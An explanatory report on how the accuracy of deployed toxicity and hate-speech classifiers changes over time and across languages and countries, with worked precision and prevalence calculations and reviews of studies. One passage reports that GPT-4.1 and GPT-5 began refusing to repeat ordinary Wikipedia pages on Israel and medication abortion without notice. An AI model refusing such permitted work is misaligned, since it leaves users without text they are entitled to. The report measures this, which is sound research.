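# Re-testing deployed classifiers over time, by language and by country

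## What does a classifier's score measure, and why measure it again?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to a category, such as an X-ray to "tumour" or a social media post to "hate speech". News sites, platforms and researchers use text classifiers to find abuse among far more messages than people could read. A developer usually publishes such a classifier with a figure for how well it did on a test set, a collection of items that people have labelled by hand. Developers tend to collect the test set once, and mostly in English. Other people then download the classifier or send text to it over the internet, sometimes for years, and keep quoting the figure. Re-testing means running a deployed classifier again on newly collected items. Whether re-testing is worthwhile depends partly on what the original figure measured.

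### From text to score to decision

Perspective API, a free online service from Google's Jigsaw unit, has one of the fullest public records of any commercial classifier. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 and will close it on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* reports almost two billion requests a day, from more than 1,000 partners in 18 languages. A website sends Perspective a piece of text and gets back a number between 0 and 1. One sample comment in Google's tutorial *Get started with Perspective API* gets a toxicity score of 0.9. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Perspective also returns separate scores for insults, threats, profanity and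 attacks on identity.

Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, reconstructed how the score is produced. At least ten crowd workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", and Jigsaw merged their ratings into a single label. Its engineers then trained a neural network on many of these labelled comments to predict the label that raters would give a new comment. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe a later network that reads text as raw bytes, combines neighbouring bytes into blocks of up to four, and computes a toxicity probability from these blocks.

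The score measures how likely a reader is to find the comment toxic. Rieder and Skop point out that it does not measure how bad the comment is, so a mild insult that everybody recognises can score higher than a veiled threat. The likelihood also depends on how common toxic comments are. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set of comments of which half were toxic. Suppose that a comment scoring 0.9 in that set had a nine in ten chance of being toxic. On a forum where one comment in a hundred is toxic, the chance would be about one in twelve, provided that toxic and harmless comments each score as they did in the balanced set. The forum has far more harmless comments for each toxic one, so a larger share of its high-scoring comments are harmless.

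To turn a score into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold above which a comment counts as toxic, and people choose different thresholds. Commenting software from the Coral Project rejects comments that score above 0.8 by default. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, counted text as toxic above 0.5. A comment that scores 0.7 therefore counts as toxic in that study but is not rejected under Coral's default setting. The site also decides what to do with a flagged comment. It can warn the writer, put the comment in a moderator's queue or hide it, though Jigsaw itself advises against fully automated moderation. So a test result for Perspective applies only to the threshold used, unless the test covers all thresholds.

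### Recall, precision and prevalence

With a threshold in place, a tester can compare the classifier's decisions with the human labels. Recall is the share of hateful items that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are hateful. Moderators usually care about precision because it measures how much of the queue is worth reading.

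Precision depends on something outside the classifier, namely prevalence, the share of all items that are truly hateful. Write π for prevalence, t for recall and f for the false-positive rate. Hateful items that the classifier catches make up πt of everything posted. Harmless items that it flags make up (1 − π)f. Hence

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

Academic test sets often contain a large share of hateful items because their makers searched for them, but real traffic contains few. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had people label random samples of the tweets posted on 21 September 2022, in eight languages and in four English-speaking countries. On average, 0.7% were hateful, with 1.7% in India and 0.2% in Kenya. The table applies the formula to a classifier with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%, for 100,000 posts at each of those three percentages and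 at an even split.

| Prevalence | Hateful posts caught | Harmless posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40,000 | 1,000 | 98% |
| 1.7% (India) | 1,360 | 1,966 | 41% |
| 0.7% (average) | 560 | 1,986 | 22% |
| 0.2% (Kenya) | 160 | 1,996 | 7% |

The classifier is the same in every row. A developer who reported 98% from a balanced test set would be correct, and a moderator who found that nearly four in five flags were wrong would have no reason to think anything had broken.

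The calculation is, if anything, too optimistic, because it assumes that the false-positive rate stays constant. That rate depends on which harmless posts people write. Tonneau and colleagues looked at the fifty tweets that the best classifier scored highest in each language or country, and found that on average 32.3% of them were offensive but not hateful. A hate speech classifier will probably make more mistakes where people swear more, even if hate is no more common there.

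Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, does not show any of this. At a prevalence of 0.7%, a program that never flagged anything would be 99.3% accurate, while the classifier in the table would be 97.9% accurate. This matters legally because the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act*, argue that plain accuracy does not suit categories as imbalanced as these.

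F1 and average precision are better summaries. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. For the classifier above it is 0.88 on the balanced set and 0.35 at a prevalence of 0.7%. Average precision needs no threshold. The tester ranks all items from the highest score to the lowest, calculates the precision down to each truly hateful item, and averages those values. If five posts include two hateful ones, ranked first and fourth, the values are 1 and 0.5 and the average precision is 0.75. On a large test set this amounts to the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. Random guessing gives an average precision about equal to the prevalence. An average precision of 10% is therefore about fourteen times better than chance on tweets of which 0.7% are hateful, but far worse than chance on a balanced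 set. Comparing two average precisions requires knowing the prevalence in each test set.

### Why a published score can stop holding

People who write abuse change how they write it. Lees and colleagues describe misspellings, emoji and deliberate disguise as common ways to get an attack past a classifier that relies on a fixed vocabulary, and they designed the newer Perspective model to work from bytes partly for this reason. A test set collected before a group of users moved its insults into emoji contains none of those insults, so a good score on it doesn't show whether the classifier catches them. A change in the prevalence of abuse also changes the inputs, and as the table shows, it can ruin precision even without new vocabulary.

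The category can also change while the inputs stay the same. Hartmann and colleagues note that platforms have loosened their content rules since 2024. If a post broke a platform's rules before such a change and is allowed after it, an unchanged classifier still gives it the same score, but a flag that used to be correct is now a false positive. The post's label in the old test set is also out of date. The term "drift" covers changes over time in either the inputs or what counts as the category.

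Sometimes the classifier itself has changed. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without always telling its users. When Pozzobon and colleagues re-scored a well-known set of text prompts, 49% fewer prompts counted as toxic than under the published scores. OpenAI offers its moderation classifier under a name ending in "latest", and Hartmann and colleagues observe that the model behind that name may change. People who download a classifier and keep using the same file do not have this problem.

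Finally, a score can fail even when nothing has changed over time, if someone uses the classifier in a setting where nobody has tested it. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which researchers compared Perspective's toxicity scores with human coders' judgements of political incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. Even at the best threshold, F1 was only 0.33. Jigsaw had built Perspective to predict how readers would take a comment in a discussion, and incivility among politicians is a different category in a different setting. The same problem arises, less obviously, in a new locale, meaning a language as used in one place, such as English in Kenya.

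No single re-test detects every kind of change. If a tester re-scores the old items and keeps the old labels, any difference must come from the provider's changes to the classifier. Relabeling the old items shows whether the category has changed. Testing how the classifier handles new ways of writing requires new items, and testing how it performs in a locale requires items from that locale. A tester who updates everything at once gets a current figure, which may be what a user wants, but cannot tell why it differs from the last one.

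### Shared re-testing and private monitoring

Companies already check their own classifiers after release. Lees and colleagues evaluated theirs on 1.3 million records in twelve languages, derived from live Perspective traffic and labelled by annotators. They treated the result as their most important measure, which makes sense because no outside collection could come as close to what Perspective's users send. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a study of current practice in companies, describes teams that track performance separately for each customer segment. When the data shift, these teams ask business analysts why, and the cause may be as ordinary as a marketing campaign. An outsider might not see the shift at all, and would not have the analysts' explanation for it.

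But outsiders cannot re-run a test on private traffic or check its labels. The provider may also miss things. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, Perspective's toxicity model did well on the team's test set, and the team also audited its human labels. Users still found that the model gave high scores to harmless comments that mentioned a race, religion or gender. In a 2019 presentation, Jigsaw gave the example of a plain announcement of a gay and lesbian film festival, which a naively trained model scored at 0.82. Jigsaw credited its public demo with helping the team find and fix faults.

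Shared re-testing uses test sets that people outside the company can obtain and inspect, such as the *HateDay* tweets. Anyone can run several classifiers on the same items, compare them, and dispute a label. Most of the classifiers that large platforms run cannot be tested this way because, as Tonneau and colleagues note, industry models are typically not available to the public. Shared re-testing also does not show what a platform does after the classifier produces a score, which depends on the platform's threshold and its human reviewers. A poor result for a public classifier is therefore weak evidence about moderation on any particular platform.

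According to the European Commission, the Digital Services Act has required online intermediaries since 17 February 2024 to publish reports at least once a year that include the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. Wei and colleagues observe that the Act doesn't specify which data companies should measure accuracy on or whose judgement counts as the truth. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, which examines Meta's disclosures, adds that counting an automated system's actions cannot reveal its mistakes, since a person has to judge which actions were wrong. Zornetta (2026) regards the audits that Article 37 of the Act requires as an answer to the old complaint that nobody could verify platforms' disclosures. An audit might well establish that a platform reported its figure honestly, but that figure would be comparable with another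 platform's only if both had tested on the same items or on samples drawn and labelled in the same way.

### The case for re-testing, and the case against

The case for re-testing starts from the gap between test and use. *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* (2022) treats a benchmark as an imperfect model of the world and proposes dynamic benchmarking as one way to deal with the mismatch. In a dynamic benchmark, the organisers renew the test items from round to round, where a round is one full cycle of collecting, labelling and scoring. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) say that tests of AI systems before release mostly take place in controlled settings that cannot account for real use, and that too little information passes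 between the organisations involved after release. Public re-testing would supply some of that information. Both sources show that scores could go wrong, but advocates of re-testing also need to show that scores move far enough, over a year or two or from one country to the next, to change which classifier a user should pick or where the threshold should sit. They also need to show that repeated tests would find this out sooner than users' complaints would.

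Labelling new test data repeatedly has drawbacks, however. It takes a lot of work. *HateDay* needed 36 annotators, each of whom labelled 20,000 tweets, and at a prevalence of 0.2% the Kenyan sample would contain only about 40 hateful ones. Pozzobon and colleagues point out that the work can also harm the people who do it. New test items also make scores harder to compare over time. If a classifier's average precision is 40% on last year's items and 35% on this year's, the classifier may have got worse, or the new items may be harder. A fixed test set avoids that doubt. Re-testing may also add little when the classifier itself does not change. A downloaded file normally gives the same text the same score every time, so if the language it classifies changes slowly, another round may produce the same result. Rao and colleagues list the best interval for monitoring as an open question.

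## How much do scores change as time passes?

Researchers have run unchanged classifiers on posts from successive years and resubmitted old texts to online classifiers that had already scored them. Resubmitting texts has revealed large, unannounced changes. Tests on posts from successive years have also shown falling scores, but some of those declines have little to do with the classifier's age.

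### Twenty models on six years of Reddit posts

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on English Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, taken from a labelled dataset of online attacks in Singapore. The models ranged from small, freely downloadable ones such as FLAN-T5-small to GPT-4o, and included Perspective and OpenAI's moderation classifier. The researchers told each language model to classify every post as "respectful" or "toxic". They then calculated F1 twice for each year, once with "hateful" as the category sought and once with "non-hateful".

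GPT-4o had the best average, but its F1 on hateful posts fell every year, from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022. Most other models also did worse on hateful posts over the period and better on non-hateful ones. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that the models rely on older uses of words and miss newer ones. "Gammon", for example, went from meaning ham to being a political insult.

A change in the mix of posts would produce the same pattern, since F1 on hateful posts falls with their prevalence. *Hatevolution* does not give the share for each year, but it follows from the scores. FLAN-T5-small scored 0 on hateful posts in every year, so it never caught one, and it evidently labelled nearly everything non-hateful. Write p for the share of posts that are non-hateful. A classifier that labels every post non-hateful has a recall of 1 on the non-hateful posts and a precision of p, so

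F1 = 2p / (1 + p).

FLAN-T5-small's F1 on non-hateful posts rose from 0.67 in 2017 to 0.83 in 2022. Solving for p gives 0.50 and 0.71, which means that the hateful share fell from about 50% to about 29%. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged almost nothing either, and its scores imply the same shares to within a percentage point. (The fall need not mean that hate became rarer on Reddit. It may only reflect how the makers of the dataset chose the posts.)

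A hypothetical classifier that never gets better or worse catches 80% of the hateful posts and flags 30% of the harmless ones every year. The table shows its F1 beside GPT-4o's.

| Year | Hateful share implied by the scores | GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts | F1 of the unchanging classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 50% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 2018 | 38% | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 2019 | 33% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2020 | 32% | 0.64 | 0.65 |
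| 2021 | 30% | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 2022 | 29% | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The mix of posts alone seems to account for about four-fifths of GPT-4o's fall in score. This check is not part of *Hatevolution*, and the shares are approximate.

A model's two F1 scores for a year, combined with the share of posts that are hateful, determine its recall and false-positive rate. GPT-4o's 2017 scores fit a set of only 120 posts, in which it caught 48 of 60 hateful posts and flagged 18 of 60 harmless ones. The scores of Perspective and OpenAI's moderation classifier fit the same split. With so few posts, an F1 of 0.76 has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so 2017 is a poor starting point for a trend. From 2018 on, GPT-4o's false-positive rate stayed between about 34% and 37%, while its recall fell from about 87% in 2018 to about 80% in 2022. That could be a real decline, but the 2018 figure is based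 on only about 83 hateful posts, and the difference could well be chance. Perspective caught about a third of the hateful posts and flagged 7% or 8% of the harmless ones in both 2017 and 2022, even though its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.49 to 0.44.

This design also makes any ageing hard to detect. A classifier ages when people use it on posts written after its training ended, and the Reddit set contains no such posts for GPT-4o. The model's training data ran to October 2023, so it may have included text from every year in the test.

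### New words

Di Bonaventura and colleagues also tested new words directly. They labelled 341 sentences from Reddit and paired each with a copy in which a new expression replaced an older one. The change didn't alter the meaning, so a classifier should give both sentences the same label. The new expressions dated from 2020 to 2023. Some named new things, such as "long covid", some were built from existing words, such as "doomscrolling", and some were old words with a new sense, such as "ice" for vehicles that run on petrol or diesel.

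Six of the 20 models changed their label for more than 10% of the pairs. FLAN-T5-large had the highest rate, at 16%. GPT-4o changed its label for 9.4% and Perspective for 2.9%. Perspective also had the highest F1 in this experiment, averaged over hateful and non-hateful sentences. A low rate of changed labels doesn't by itself show that a model works well. OpenAI's moderation classifier had a rate of 0% because it gave every sentence the same label.

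The newness of the words probably did not cause the changes. The training data for GPT-3.5 ended in September 2021, so if newness were the cause, the model should have changed its label most often for words from 2022. It changed its label for 12% of the pairs with words from 2020, 22% of those from 2021, and 12% of those from 2022. Di Bonaventura and colleagues give no rate for pairs in which one familiar word replaces another, so some of the changes may have come from rewording alone. "Doomscrolling" and "long covid" are also not insults. The experiment shows that some models change their labels when a sentence changes slightly, but it provides little evidence about whether they would miss a new slur.

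### Do old benchmarks pick the wrong models?

For someone choosing a classifier, a change in the models' ranking matters more than a fall in every model's score. Di Bonaventura and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the ranking of the 20 models in their two experiments with the ranking on four established hate speech benchmarks. The correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The eight coefficients range from −0.31 to 0.19, and the researchers conclude that fixed benchmarks are an unreliable guide over time. All eight 90% confidence intervals include zero, so even at face value the figures do not establish that models that do well on old benchmarks tend to do badly on the new tests.

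The coefficients also do not match the scores printed in the same paper. *Hatevolution* reports a correlation of −0.27 between the Reddit posts and HateCheck, one of the four old benchmarks, which consists of short test sentences written to probe particular weaknesses. Ranking the 20 models by their printed scores gives +0.70. All eight coefficients, recalculated this way, lie between 0.57 and 0.75. The mismatch extends to correlations among the old benchmarks. For HateCheck and Dynabench, the paper reports 0.39, but the printed scores give 0.93. The paper does not explain the difference, and the scores seem safer to rely on.

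On those scores, models that did badly on the old benchmarks usually did badly on the Reddit posts too, but the old benchmarks were much less useful for choosing among the good models. For the ten models that did best on the Reddit posts, the recalculated correlations with the four benchmarks are slightly negative, between −0.13 and −0.35. GPT-4o came first on the Reddit posts and eleventh on a benchmark of implicit hate. Three models trained on Dynabench data took the top three places on HateCheck but came ninth, tenth and eleventh on the Reddit posts. Ten models are too few to prove much, and selecting the best performers on one test tends to weaken its correlation with any other. The tests also differ in more than age, because the Reddit posts come from a Singaporean dataset, and a classifier that handles American insults well may miss Singaporean ones.

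### Studies that kept the mix of posts constant

Several older studies avoided the problem of a shifting mix. *Building for Tomorrow* (Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga, 2022) used three large datasets: tweets for or against gender equality from 2014 to 2019, tweets with positive or negative sentiment from 2013 to 2020, and Amazon book reviews from 2000 to 2018. The researchers sampled the same number of items from each year, with the same proportions of the two classes. They trained classifiers on each single year and tested them on every other year, so they could average the results for each gap between training and testing.

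On the gender-equality tweets, even the best approach did more than 10% worse on tweets from five years after its training data than on tweets from the same year. The mix of classes cannot explain this fall. The fall was modest on the sentiment tweets, and there was none on later years' book reviews. Vocabulary also changed more in the tweets. In both sets, about 60% of each year's words appeared in no other year, whereas the book reviewers' vocabulary was more stable. The labels on the gender-equality tweets may be unreliable, because they came from the tweets' hashtags rather than human judgement. If campaigners on one side started using the other side's hashtags, the labels would have become less accurate, and the classifiers would have seemed to get worse.

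Alkhalifa and colleagues found that the models declined at similar rates, so the model that did best on same-year data was generally still the best years later. An old test can therefore still help in choosing a classifier. This finding agrees at least partly with the recalculated rankings from *Hatevolution*. They also looked for warning signs that would not require new labels. The most consistent sign was a "familiarity score", the number of words that the new texts share with the training texts, divided by the number found only in the new texts. Its correlation with performance was between 0.49 and 0.58 on the three datasets. The score would therefore explain about a quarter to a third of the variation in performance, which is enough to suggest when to re-test but not to replace the test.

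A modern classifier usually starts from a pretrained model, which has learned from a lot of unlabelled text before it sees any labelled examples. In *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2022), Agarwal and Nenkova asked how much pretraining protects a classifier's scores as time passes. For four English tasks, they trained models on data from one period and tested them on data from all later periods. The table shows the average change, in points, between a model's first test period and later ones. RoBERTa is a widely used pretrained model from 2019. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

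| Task | RoBERTa | No pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Finding names in tweets, 2014–2019 | +3.2 | −6.6* |
| Restoring capital letters in news text, 1987–2004 | −1.1 | −1.5* |
| Judging the sentiment of product reviews, 2001–2018 | +2.5* | −0.2 |
| Sorting news articles by subject, 1987–2004 | −3.7* | −5.7* |

RoBERTa got significantly worse only at sorting news articles, and it got better at judging sentiment. Without pretraining, three of the four declines were significant. Studies from before about 2019 may make ageing look so serious because many of them used models without pretraining, whose vocabulary was limited to their training set.

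These results are not enough to conclude that hate speech classifiers built on pretrained models stay accurate over time. RoBERTa's pretraining text overlapped with the years in all four tests, so, like GPT-4o, it had probably been trained on text from the years treated as the future. Agarwal and Nenkova doubt that this overlap matters much. Two older representations, whose pretraining ended by 2014, also did better on reviews from 2016 to 2018 than on earlier ones. But the researchers deliberately chose tasks whose correct answers do not change over time, such as identifying names in tweets. The correct answer for hate speech can change, because a word can become a slur or stop being one.

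They also found that retraining RoBERTa on more recent labelled data helped on all four tasks, by between 0.4 and 5.8 points on average. A classifier can therefore keep its score from year to year and still be worse than one trained today. Re-testing would reveal this only if it also included newer classifiers.

Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) found larger falls with *Wild-Time*, a collection of datasets for studying change over time, when they trained models on earlier years and tested them on later ones. Accuracy at sorting HuffPost headlines into news categories fell from 79.4% on held-out headlines from the training years (up to 2015) to 70.4% on headlines from 2016 to 2018. For predicting a scientific paper's field from its title, it fell from 53.8% to 45.9%. The biggest fall, from 98.0% to 79.5%, was in guessing the gender of pupils in American school yearbook photographs, with training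 photographs from before 1970 and test photographs from the following decades. The falls average 11.5 points across all six tasks, although the abstract gives an average drop of 20%.

These figures cannot show how often classifiers get worse, because Yao and colleagues accepted a dataset only if performance on it fell substantially. That rule suited their purpose, which was to test remedies on hard cases. They tried 13 training methods, including several designed to cope with changing data, and none was consistently better than ordinary training. If no training method reliably prevents a decline, an operator has more reason to check for one.

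### Evidence on newer classifiers

It is hard to find tests that follow a current hate speech classifier through posts written after its training. *HALTT* (2026), which describes how to build a dictionary of hate terms covering more than a century, says that classifiers suffer "sharp performance drops" on text distant from their training period. It cites two studies for this claim, from 2020 and 2022.

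Newer evidence comes from guard models, the classifiers that check what goes into or comes out of a language model. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard model that its developers retrain whenever a new kind of harmful content appears in live traffic. On one such topic, misinformation about territorial sovereignty, the original version scored 21.56 out of 100. Two versions later, after retraining, the model scored 98.98. Other freely available guard models also did much worse than the final version on the new scenarios.

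A score of 21.56 is not a typical decline. The developers retrained the model because it had failed on this topic, and the comparison leaves out topics on which it performed adequately. But its results on six general safety benchmarks stayed about level from the first version to the last. Someone who looked only at those benchmarks would have had no reason to prefer the retrained version and no warning that the original let most of this misinformation through. New test items exposed the gap that these fixed benchmarks missed. An average over all of a month's traffic might have missed it too, if the topic was rare.

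These studies give no general rate at which a classifier loses accuracy. The change in scores over five years differed considerably between book reviews and tweets about gender equality, and between RoBERTa and models without pretraining. The largest recent failure came from a single new topic, not from a slow decline across all topics. A yearly test would measure a slow decline well, but when a new topic appears suddenly, it matters more how soon someone collects examples of it.

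### When the classifier changes without notice

The evidence that online classifiers themselves change is more straightforward, because the tester can hold everything else constant. Pozzobon and colleagues used prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence beginnings that researchers use to test whether a language model will continue them with something toxic. Its makers had scored the prompts with Perspective before September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues re-scored them with Perspective in February 2023, the number that scored above 0.5 had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (they report 49%). The average score fell from 0.29 to 0.19.

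About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way. The most extreme cases suggest that Perspective had improved. A sentence about an Indonesian football club called Semen Padang fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and a question about developing an "IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Several of the prompts whose scores rose most contained swear words run together or spelled in unusual ways, which the older version had missed. However, these are the largest differences in the collection, and the prompts have no human labels, so re-scoring them doesn't show how much more accurate Perspective became.

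Even an improvement of this kind causes problems when people compare old scores with new ones. HELM, from Stanford University, is a "living" benchmark, meaning that its organisers keep adding language models. To measure toxicity, they have each model continue 1,000 of the prompts and use Perspective to score the results. At the time of the study, HELM covered 37 models and kept the scores each had received when it was added. Pozzobon and colleagues re-scored all the stored continuations in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. The share of toxic continuations changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed position in the ranking, which runs from least to most toxic. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd.

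These models' generated text was exactly the same as before, and the changes in score were small. Many models had nearly equal toxic shares, so a small change was enough to reorder them. For example, text-curie-001 climbed twelve places because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, while OpenAI's text-davinci-002 kept its share of 10.1% and still dropped three places as others moved past it. The models with the least toxic output before re-scoring were still among the least toxic afterwards, so a user who wanted one of the safest models would have chosen much the same ones from either ranking. But it would have been a mistake to read meaning into the difference between 23rd and 35th place.

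Research papers had the same problem. Researchers who proposed a way to make language models less toxic often scored their own model's output but copied the scores of competing methods from earlier papers. If Perspective had become more lenient in between, the new method looked better than it was. A common measure, "expected maximum toxicity", is the highest score among 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over prompts. For UDDIA, a method from a paper only a few months old, the published figure was 33.2%, and re-scoring gave 23.6%. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain such a difference. The scores of the competing methods also fell, but by different proportions, so multiplying the old figures by a constant would not have corrected them. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to re-score everything they compare, and maintainers of living benchmarks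 to keep a control set of texts for detecting changes.

Even re-scoring can mislead if it is incomplete. Researchers usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts. When Pozzobon and colleagues re-scored only the continuations, the language models looked less toxic than in the published results. When they re-scored the prompts too, measured toxicity rose again, especially for toxic prompts. Many prompts that scored high in 2020 were harmless sentences like the one about the football club, and harmless prompts tend to get harmless continuations. The new scores moved these prompts out of the toxic group, and those that remained drew more toxic continuations.

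The study is more than three years old but remains a main source on the subject. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, relies on it for evidence that moderation scores are unstable over time. Nobody will be able to repeat the study once Perspective closes at the end of 2026, because Perspective's old versions were never available for download.

In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social and political topics and kept the version of each page fixed. They send the pages to OpenAI's moderation classifier every week. Every two weeks, they also ask GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat the text of each page, and count how often the models refuse.

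Refusals were rare, between 1.2% and 3.9% depending on the model. But GPT-4.1 began refusing many more pages related to Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing material on medication abortion in early September. OpenAI had announced neither change. Dai and colleagues note that both coincided with political events, which is suggestive at most. In their first run, text length was the stated reason for 103 of GPT-4.1's 166 refusals, so from 15 August they shortened texts refused for length and tried again. Retrying can only remove refusals, so it does not explain the rise in refusals on Israel, but it does make figures from before and after that date harder to compare.

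Dai and colleagues also found a service that had not changed. OpenAI still offered an older moderation classifier under the name "text-moderation-latest". When they sent it texts from an earlier study, the results matched those recorded in July 2024. So a provider may still be using the same model under a name ending in "latest". A tester who has kept old texts and their scores can check this easily, since the comparison needs no new labels.

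Many people now use general language models as classifiers, as Di Bonaventura and colleagues did with GPT-4o, and they have few ways other than re-testing to find out whether the model has changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documentation of nine companies that sell access to language models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. All nine offered version names with a date or number, but only two published a list showing which version a general name such as "gpt-5" currently stood for, and only two marked safety-relevant changes in their release notes. DeepSeek used the single name "deepseek-chat" for ten successive releases over 19 months. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one in the company's published safety tests.

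A fixed version name helps, but it may not cover the instructions that a company adds to each request or the safety filter around the model. Abraham and Bucknall point out that a company can change either one while the model itself stays the same. Six of the nine companies in their study had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way, which may discourage outsiders from checking. One person did the scoring, from public documents, so the study shows what the companies disclose and not how often they make changes. Exact re-testing seems technically possible. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a code computed from its contents and keeps old versions available, so a tester who notes the code can later run exactly the same classifier again.

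## How much do scores differ between languages and countries?

Hate speech classifiers' scores on *HateDay*, the tweet dataset from Tonneau and colleagues, differ widely between places. Some of those differences would remain even if a classifier worked equally well everywhere, because hate is more common in some places than in others. But large differences also appear when testers keep the share of hateful items the same, or give a classifier the same sentence in several languages.

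### One day of tweets in eight languages and four countries

Tonneau and colleagues drew 240,000 tweets at random from those posted on 21 September 2022. They took 20,000 in each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and 20,000 English tweets from each of four countries (the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya). Three annotators labelled each tweet, and there were 36 annotators in all, which works out to a separate team of three for each of the 12 samples.

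Tonneau and colleagues ran publicly available hate speech classifiers and Perspective on these samples. For Perspective, they used the score for attacks on identity, which is closer to hate speech than its general toxicity score. Average precision on the samples was 9.4%, compared with 40% on academic hate speech datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck's short test sentences. Classifiers did especially badly in non-European languages. Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective did better than the academic models but still performed very poorly. Tonneau and colleagues concluded that public classifiers make too many mistakes to remove posts without human review. Moderators who check flagged posts could deal with much more of the hate, but they would have a lot to read.

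The three averages are not directly comparable, because the test sets contain very different shares of hateful items. About 70% of HateCheck sentences are hateful, so random guessing would score about 70% there and 0.7% on the tweets. If the scores of hateful and harmless posts formed two bell curves of equal width, with the hateful curve centred 1.54 standard deviations higher, the same classifier would have an average precision of about 9% when 0.7% of posts are hateful, 49% when 10% are, and 86% when half are. This calculation is not from *HateDay*, and real scores may not follow bell curves. But it illustrates why the fall from 40% to 9.4% does not by itself show that everyday tweets are harder to classify than academic test items.

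The classifiers' mistakes are better evidence of difficulty. About a third of the tweets that the best classifiers scored highest were offensive but not hateful. Tonneau and colleagues also found that the groups academic datasets concentrate on are often not the groups that people attack most on Twitter, and that this mismatch varies from place to place. A classifier trained mostly on attacks against one set of groups may do well on a test set about the same groups but miss attacks on others.

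The samples are a limited guide to national differences. They cover one day on one platform, so a single news story could have raised the amount of hate in one country. Each sample also had its own team of annotators, so some of the difference between India's 1.7% and Kenya's 0.2% may come from how strict each team was.

The classifiers in *HateDay* date from 2024 or earlier. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) describes a later test, also on representative samples that people labelled in each language. It covers the five most downloaded open classifiers for each language, Perspective, and GPT-5.1, which received instructions but no training examples. The researchers calculated average precision for the open classifiers and Perspective, which return scores, and precision and recall for GPT-5.1, which returned only a decision. If GPT-5.1 had a precision of 40%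 and a recall of 50% in some language, the 40% should be compared with another classifier's precision at the threshold where its recall is also 50%, not with its average precision.

### How much of a gap is the classifier's fault?

As the first section showed, a classifier with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2% in both countries has a precision of 41% at India's prevalence but only 7% at Kenya's. Prevalence does not explain all the results in *HateDay*, however. Only 0.3% of the Nigerian tweets were hateful, less than half the average for all samples, but average precision was 30.9% in Nigeria and 12.3% in the United States. Under the bell-curve assumption, a classifier that separated American tweets as well as Nigerian ones would score as low as 12.3% only if about 0.05% of American tweets were hateful, a quarter of the Kenyan share. The Nigerian sample contains only about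 60 hateful tweets, so its average precision has a margin of error of roughly 12 points either way, but even the bottom of that range is above the American figure. Classifiers therefore probably separated hate from other posts better in Nigeria than in the United States. The figures alone do not explain why. Either training on Nigerian posts or more recognisable wording in Nigerian hate would produce this result.

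A tester can remove the effect of prevalence by calculating every locale's result as if the same share of posts were hateful everywhere. For a classifier with a threshold, the tester measures recall and the false-positive rate in each locale, then uses them to calculate precision at one common prevalence. The table shows this calculation for three invented cases, all with a recall of 80%.

| Case | Prevalence | False-positive rate | Precision at own prevalence | Precision at 0.7% |
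|---|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier in India | 1.7% | 2% | 41% | 22% |
| The same classifier in Kenya | 0.2% | 2% | 7% | 22% |
| A better classifier in Kenya | 0.2% | 1% | 14% | 36% |

Moderators can use precision at each place's own prevalence to estimate how much of their queue will be harmless. In Kenya, even the better classifier would send them about six harmless posts for every hateful one. Precision at a common prevalence is more useful to developers looking for where the classifier needs work. The Indian case has much higher precision than either Kenyan one at local prevalence, but the better Kenyan classifier makes half as many mistakes on harmless posts and has higher precision at a common prevalence of 0.7%. A benchmark that published only one of the two columns would mislead either moderators or developers.

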